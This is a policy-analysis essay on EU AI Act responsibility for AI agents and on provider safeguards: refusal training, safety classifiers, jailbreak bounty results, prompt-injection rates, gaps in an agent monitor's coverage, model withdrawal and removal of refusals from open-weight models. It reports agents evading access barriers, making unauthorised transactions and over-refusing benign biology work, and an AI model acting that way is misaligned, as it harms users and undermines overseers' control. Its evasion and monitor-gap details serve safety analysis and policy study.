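The software company is still the provider of an ordinary AI system, and general law, such as contract and banking law, still applies. But the AI Act does not require anyone to assess how the new permissions affect the agent's safety. The model's provider should test the model with the tools it is likely to have, as the Code requires, but the provider will not know this bank's payment limits.

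Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly separated roles. These assumptions hold for many conventional systems but are less reliable for agents that can plan, use tools and adapt. A model provider cannot foresee everything that will happen once its model is built into a particular agent, so they conclude that firms must keep revising their risk management while the agent is in use. They still think providers are best placed to deal with some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data.

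An experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine, illustrates how much the setting can matter. In the first trial, the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with a newer model, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a good result in the provider's office may not hold at a customer's.

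Gardhouse and colleagues focus on high-risk agents that run on a systemic-risk model. The Act applies most fully to these agents, so their criticisms probably apply even more strongly to the bank's agent, which is not high-risk.

An agent can also enter a high-risk area without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a bank gives an office agent access to all its mailboxes and tells it to clear the backlog. The agent finds 200 job applications, ranks them and sends rejections. A tool bought for this task would clearly be high-risk. Schnurr argues that Article 25 handles such cases badly, because it depends on someone having changed the intended purpose, while here the purpose emerged from the agent's behaviour. A general-purpose agent has usually had no conformity assessment either, so there is no original purpose to compare the new one with.

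Schnurr asks the AI Office to clarify who is responsible but does not choose between the agent's provider and the firm that uses it. Responsibility could arguably be divided according to control. The provider decides whether the agent pauses for approval before rejecting an applicant, and the bank decides whether the agent can open those mailboxes. Schnurr also warns against making the test too broad. If an employer became a provider whenever an employee summarised a CV with a chatbot, many ordinary firms would face duties meant for a few.

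Draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 would put more pressure on the agent's provider. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer is not enough if that material shows such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. So a company could not advertise an agent for "every department" and exclude recruitment in the small print. This would close a loophole, but the guidelines are still a draft. They also concern the list of high-risk uses, so they would not help with an agent that can move money.

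### What contracts can and cannot settle

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its parts. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to the list of parts in July 2026, so a developer whose model goes into a credit-scoring tool clearly has to sign such an agreement.

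Contracts can fill several gaps in the Act. For instance, according to Schnurr, a firm that modifies a system does not appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider. The parties can agree to tell each other about modifications, updates and incidents, and can specify tests for the customer to run after fine-tuning. They can also decide who pays if the agent makes a mistaken transfer.

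The parties to a contract have much less freedom to decide who counts as the provider. Article 25 lets them allocate duties differently by contract only when a firm puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, not when it substantially modifies a system or gives it a new purpose. If the bank uses its agent to assess credit, a clause that makes the software company "responsible for all AI Act compliance" may entitle the bank to compensation, but the regulator will still treat the bank as the provider.

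It is also unclear what a supplier gains by forbidding high-risk uses. A clear prohibition ends the supplier's duty to cooperate with a firm that turns its system into a high-risk one. But Schnurr notes that the rule on written agreements has no matching exception, so the supplier might still have to help if its product becomes a component of a high-risk system. He wrote before the July amendment was final, but the final text did not solve this problem. He also asks whether a supplier must back up its prohibition with technical safeguards. Because adding a prohibition to a contract takes little effort, the supplier should probably have to add safeguards where it hosts the system and can block the forbidden use.

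The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could help small firms that cannot negotiate with a large developer. However, legislators added AI models to the rule on agreements but not to the provision on these terms, which mentions only tools, services, components and processes.

Written agreements are even harder to arrange when a model's weights are open. The rule exempts people who publish open-source tools and components, but not those who publish general-purpose models. A developer may therefore need an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on its downloaded model, including firms it has never heard of. A standard licence might serve as the agreement, but a developer cannot provide technical access or tailored help to an unknown user through a licence alone.

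Even a well-drafted contract binds only those who sign it. The software company can promise to repay the bank for mistaken transfers, and the bank can promise not to raise the agent's limits without telling the company. But if an attacker uses the agent against a hospital, neither the attacker nor the hospital is a party to the contract.

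## Do a provider's safeguards hold when it hosts the model itself?

If the provider hosts the model, even an attacker not bound by any contract must send every request through computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. The provider can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to get past some of these safeguards. How much harm the safeguards prevent is much less certain, and they also block a good deal of legitimate work.

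### Refusals trained into the model

In refusal training, a provider rewards the model for declining dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. This changes the model's weights, so every product built on the model gets the same refusals without any work by the product's developer.

Some prompts, called *jailbreaks*, get past this training. A *universal jailbreak* is a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, that universal jailbreaks are the main worry for weapons, because a beginner would need reliable and detailed help with many different steps.

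OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's most capable widely released model, describes a test of refusal training without the filters that normally surround the model. OpenAI had other AI models write jailbreaks aimed at its earlier models, then counted how often each model refused.

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
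| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate risk | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe risk | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber-attacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

These are the developer's own figures, and they exaggerate the progress because the prompts were meant to beat the older models. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to train Astra. About one in twelve of the cyber prompts still got past this layer.

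Refusals can also differ widely between models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which three of Anthropic's Claude models were asked to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some benign. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8% of the toxins, but also 37.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of the toxins. A provider may have good reason to guard a weaker model less, but a software company that switches to a cheaper model from the same provider could lose a safeguard and might not notice.

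### Filters around the model

Because refusals can fail, providers also use *classifiers*, usually smaller AI models that score a conversation for danger and stop it if the score is too high. The host runs them, so they can also protect downstream products.

Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic builds them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what is not. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for instance, while help with buying restricted chemicals is not.
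2. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category.
3. Other software produces many variants of these, including translations and known kinds of jailbreak.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier on the questions and another on the answers, and adds harmless material so that they learn to let it through.

After each token the model writes, the classifier for answers estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. A customer's product can therefore show text as the model writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

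In their main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by a prototype classifier system, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept releasing text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it.

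The prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. It raised refusals on Anthropic's own chat service by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews such filters, reports that the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. These results often appear next to the 3,000 hours of attacks, but those attacks targeted the prototype. The best evidence that the filter was strong therefore came from a different system than the evidence that it was practical to run.

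Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured both the strength of the same systems and the computation they needed. They had found that separate classifiers for questions and answers have a blind spot, because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the question. Their replacement reads both but needed 50% more computation, so they put a check that needs less computation in front of it.

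In the final version, that check is a *linear probe*. While the protected model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers anyway, and the probe simply takes a weighted sum of them. This costs almost nothing. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough to go on to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Here z_probe and z_classifier are the danger scores from the probe and the classifier, and a high z_final blocks the answer.

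Paid testers attacked four versions to try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A "serious" finding in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious findings | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
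| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the thirteen attacks on the older design were universal and took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic did all of this research on its own models.

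The final version has the lowest rate of serious findings, but that rate is based on only one finding, which is very little evidence. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that findings are independent, which is generous because testers learn from each other. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

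The fall in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but they measured the older design at 0.073%, and two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The clear improvement is in the computation required. *Exstill* reports an Anthropic estimate that the newer classifiers take roughly 1% of the computation for a large model, which makes it harder to justify leaving them out on those grounds.

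A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which the bank's customers would hardly notice. But that rate is an average, and users who ask about biology all day can run into the filter constantly.

### How long the safeguards last against outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards for several developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but they are getting harder to find. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives the increase as from minutes to several hours.

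Needing several hours to jailbreak a model is a real obstacle for a casual user but a modest one for a determined group, especially if someone else shares a jailbreak that works. The fortyfold figure also compares only two models, in one field. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the safeguards researcher Xander Davies attributed the improvement to developers' effort and investment, since more capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. He also described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A firm that builds on such a model should not assume that its strong protection against biological weapons extends to fraud.

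OpenAI also gave outsiders access to Astra before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the model with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 82.9% includes evasive answers that gave no real help. The other 17.1% of requests got answers of some substance, although SecureBio has noted that such answers can vary a lot in risk. The model scored 99.8% on OpenAI's own test of its answers to the most severe biology requests. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the question sets differ, but the gap is a good reason to want outside tests.

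Four private firms then tried to jailbreak Astra. They had more information than an ordinary attacker, including which layer had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which take into account how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's skills. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and the company added protections against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

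### When the model acts as an agent

Anthropic's testers asked questions about weapons and had the answers graded. The bank's agent also reads messages and moves money, and a fraudulent transfer can look exactly like a legitimate one, so a filter for dangerous text does little to stop it. Safety then depends on how the model behaves when it has tools and on what the software company lets it do.

One danger is *prompt injection*, in which an email or web page that the agent reads for its user contains hostile instructions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, took 1,810 such attacks from its 2026 competitions and ran them against Astra with safeguards on. The tasks involved coding, using tools and operating a computer. An attacker with 15 attempts at a task had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

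Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of attacks. But an agent that reads a bank's mail may face many attacks. If each of 1,000 hostile messages had an independent 0.21% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9979^1000, or about 88%. The bank therefore still needs to limit what the agent can do after an attack succeeds.

OpenAI also put its models into simulated workplaces with email, sales and project software. It deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, but every task had a safe solution. In some runs the agent had a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

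| Unintended outcome | Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Any kind | GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| Unauthorised transaction | GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With the older model, a system-level safeguard, a page of instructions, prevented most of the unauthorised transactions. OpenAI's own users get these instructions by default, but a software company that builds an agent would probably have to write its own. With Astra, more of the protection comes with the model, which helps customers of firms that write poor instructions. The tests were deliberately hard, so 4.3% does not predict the rate in ordinary use, but it is still a poor basis for letting an agent move €5,000 without approval.

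In another of OpenAI's tests, the agent met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards. But the result suggests that training has reduced but not eliminated the tendency to evade restrictions.

OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. How much this protects another firm's product depends on which programming interface the firm uses. The monitor does not cover Astra on the Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On the Responses interface, the monitor can normally pause or end a task, but for some requests it can only send an alert, because it cannot connect the separate steps. It also runs while Astra is working,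 so a payment may go through before it reacts.

### Does a blocked answer prevent harm?

A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have helped the user cause it and the user cannot get equivalent help elsewhere. A blocked user may switch to a model or tool that allows the request, which is known as *displacement*. AISI found that safeguards vary between models, and this variation makes displacement easier.

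Counting successful jailbreaks can also overstate the harm, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who needs correct laboratory instructions might therefore get past the filter and still receive bad advice. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

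The largest experiment on what a model adds in practice is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody got a protocol or any help from staff beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

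Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

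The safety classifiers were off during the trial, so its result is not evidence that they work. The trial gives a very imprecise estimate of how much models without them helped participants in mid-2025. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made no difference, or may have more than doubled the success rate.

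Suppose 1,000 beginners tried the core sequence. At the internet group's rate, 66 would succeed without any AI, whatever the provider did. Hong and colleagues estimate that unfiltered AI multiplies the success rate by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, so about 87 would succeed with it, or anywhere from 46 to 155. By this rough calculation, a perfect safeguard would prevent about 21 successes on the central estimate, 89 at the top of the range and none at the bottom.

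Succeeding in the trial also falls far short of carrying out an attack, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and the participants did the steps separately. However, the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

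Developers believe the danger has grown since. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments show Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had yet recorded on a virology test. But Hong and colleagues' main finding was that high scores on such tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. The case for strong biology filters rests more on how much harm a single successful attack could do than on proof that models make success likely.

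### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions instead. Anthropic knew that most of them were harmless. It uses a "safety margin", blocking requests that are probably benign so that the filter misses fewer dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

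In August, a retrained filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model in Anthropic's own tests. Patients could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and students could ask about cells. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

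Astra's safeguards also became stricter with harmless questions. In SecureBio's test, the model refused 4.7% of benign biology requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Providers try to reduce these drawbacks by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A separate programme gives verified life scientists more permissive biology settings on some Claude models. OpenAI has similar schemes for biology and for cybersecurity.

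According to OpenAI's figures, Astra completes far more cyber defence tasks for users with vetted access. Security teams often need a working demonstration of an attack to check that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requesting one under standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. For authorised mock attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still limits Astra, since it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests at that level.

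These figures support varying access by type of user, but this puts the burden on users to prove who they are, and a small security firm or a hospital's IT department may wait longer for access than a large company. OpenAI also plans for the threat of stolen accounts and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

Vetted access is harder to apply than refusal training when a software company builds the model into a product, because the provider vets the company but the requests come from the company's users. OpenAI lets companies attach an identifier for each user to their requests, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole product. The system card does not describe the identifier as compulsory.

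Some restrictions have eased with time. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version has 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction comes from a more accurate filter, and part from the company's decision to let users look for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them.

Interruptions are harder on downstream firms than on the provider's own customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review what happened and continue. If the task runs through the API in another firm's product, it stops, and that firm has to explain the failure to its own customer.

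A hidden safeguard is even worse for a firm that builds on the model. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective for certain work on competing AI models, without telling users. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down within days. The objection was sound even though few firms were affected, because a software company that gets a poor answer needs to know whether the cause is its own code, the model or a hidden restriction.

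### When a provider withdraws a model

Withdrawal is the bluntest safeguard, because every product that uses a hosted model loses access at once. The EU's Code lists withdrawal among the steps a signatory may have to take if a risk becomes unacceptable. Fable 5 was withdrawn in this way in June 2026, although the decision did not start with the provider.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

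Willison had a script sending a short request to Fable 5 every minute. According to his log, the model answered at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time, and the request a minute later failed. A product that depended on Fable 5 alone would have failed at the same moment, wherever its users were. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days by the count in McCann (2026), *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

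The suspension probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check its findings. If the findings are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those models instead.

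In response to the episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier. By the company's own count, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in routine programming. Anthropic also reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

If a bank or its software supplier keeps a second model in reserve, that model needs its own safety tests before it takes over. Its refusals may differ from the first model's as much as the three Claude models' refusals differed from one another, and a confirmation policy that worked with the first model may not work with the second.

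## What is left of upstream mitigation when a model can be downloaded or copied?

Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 at once in June 2026, but a developer cannot do this for a model whose weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after learning from outside evaluations that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which it published for download that August. People have since downloaded that model more than three million times a month, and every copy works without OpenAI.

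Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can rely only on what it did to them beforehand, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to resist alteration. Before that point, it can also delay publication or decide against it. Theft of a hosted model's weights has much the same effect as publication, but the provider may be less prepared for it. If the provider relied on external filters to block dangerous answers, the thief gets the unfiltered model, which still has the dangerous knowledge.

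### What the provider gives up

Filters and monitors are separate programs from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run it without them, where the developer can't observe its use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can avoid the hidden marks that identify text and images as AI-generated. A developer's fix for a fault reaches only the users who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models.

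The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company. That company can filter its customers' requests, but a customer it blocks can look for another host or rent computers to run the model.

A downloaded or copied model keeps its refusal training. However, researchers have known since 2023 that further training can remove its refusals, and that even harmless training data can weaken them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A provider can therefore only hope to make removing safeguards harder.

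### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data, unlike refusal training, is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and removed text related to biological threats before training the others.

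A program searched every document for terms common in research that could also help someone make a weapon. In the main training phase, it flagged about 8% of the documents and passed the rest without further checks. The strictest version of the filter dropped all of these flagged documents. A milder version used a small AI model to reread the flagged documents in the final training phase and dropped only those the model judged relevant. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

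The researchers then asked questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what an attacker would need to know. In the harder form of the test, where a model cannot compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The team then tested the safeguard's durability by training the filtered models on the missing kind of biology. It held for up to 10,000 training steps (updates of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because ordinary firms could otherwise damage the safeguard by accident.

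The filter failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool might therefore find much of what the filter removed. The team replies that a person with the same search tool could read the text without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model may also explain the text or combine it with other sources.

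A second safeguard, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous subjects. It stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

A provider that hosts its model could take advantage of this weakness by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model and supplying it from a database only to vetted users.

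### How durable is the filter?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since someone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, some 600 times below the one-third threshold at which EU law would treat a firm that undid the filter this way as a new provider. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time.

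That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real obstacle, because the harmless biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Data for a weapon could be much harder to assemble. But a state laboratory might already have it, in which case the filter would delay the laboratory very little.

Developers of protein models usually publish the weights and rely on filtered training data as the main safeguard. For example, the developers of ESM3 removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its open version. Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without such proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect on larger models, and barely affected predictions for other proteins. But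 training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. About 78% of that model's loss in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average loss is a poor guide to how well filtering protects against other viruses.

Another, more basic objection to *Deep Ignorance* is that the same model function can be expressed in different weights, and the choice of weights affects how fast fine-tuning changes the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing the unfiltered model's weights in this way, with little compute, makes it appear as resistant as the filtered one. If that is right, the number of training steps needed to restore the filtered knowledge is a bad measure of what filtering achieves. The filtered model would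 still start with less knowledge, but the claim that it resists relearning would be much weaker.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report more encouraging results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

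All of these models are small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 440 times less than the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The one result from a larger, commercially developed model is less impressive. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two did about equally well on biology. One likely reason is that a fact repeated many times in the data still appears after half the data is removed.

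### Which risks does filtering suit?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, so a developer can remove them. They add that a tendency, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with any request, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge even after filtering.

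Of the four risks the Code specifies, filtering therefore suits biological and chemical weapons best. It probably does little to reduce a model's tendency to evade restrictions. It also suits cyber-attacks poorly, because removing the relevant knowledge would make the model worse at defence too.

Other methods try to suppress knowledge without removing the data. *DETER* (2026) describes one that is used during the main training run and aims to increase the fine-tuning needed to learn the subject later. Maiwald and colleagues mention another that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then remove that part before publishing the model and keep the complete version for trusted users.

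Claims about these defences are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to fix this with a common set of nine attacks, and uses them to test 21 open-weight models.

### Testing the worst case before release

The developer of an open model can fine-tune it before others do and measure how dangerous it becomes. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and more than $1 million for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

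Further training reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyber-attacks. The biology version scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, on all but one of the company's internal tests, where it led by one point. It did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The cyber version improved only slightly and stayed below o3. No model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints.

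OpenAI had classified o3 as below "High", the level at which it expects a model to give novices real help with a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered gpt-oss to be below that level too. On most biology tests, another existing open model matched or nearly matched the altered model's scores.

This was a serious test, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release that reported one. But it shows only what OpenAI elicited from the model in 2025. The weights stay available while training methods and tools improve, so a later attacker may elicit more.

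Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models. Each new open model might be only slightly more capable than the last, so each developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but together the releases could take open models past a dangerous level. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with its rivals.

### What happens to published models

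The AI security company 10a Labs found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, and three accounts had published 52% of these. Because the copies are spread over many accounts and sites, deleting the original upload does not remove the model.

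Production has also sped up. People published about 89 such models a month until a tool that automates most of the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

10a Labs then looked for software that uses these models and found 1,643 applications on GitHub. It classed 25% as openly malicious, such as tools designed for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

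These counts show that removing refusals is routine, but they are weak evidence of harm. They count repositories rather than users or victims, and 10a Labs relied on keyword searches and an AI model to sort the repositories. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but far smaller than frontier models. Models of this size can write abusive or fraudulent text, but they are less likely to guide someone through making a weapon.

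Firms can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to find the training examples responsible, which look harmless and so get past ordinary content filters. These examples included records of tool failures and arithmetic word problems.

A firm that checks its fine-tuned model may get a misleading result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which covers 150 versions of two models, safety scores varied, often substantially, even between versions that differed only in the random numbers used in training. A bank that fine-tunes an open model should therefore repeat its safety tests instead of relying on one good score.

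### Copying abilities through a model's answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, the rival sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The copy lacks the original provider's filters and monitors, and it reproduces the original model's refusals only if the rival leaves them in the training data. If the rival then publishes the copy's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without the original safeguards.

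However, a copy can learn only from what the original writes. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn a subject and then trained a new model on its outputs. The new model did about as well as one that had seen only harmless data. If a hosted model reliably refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, its answers will not teach a copy to explain this.

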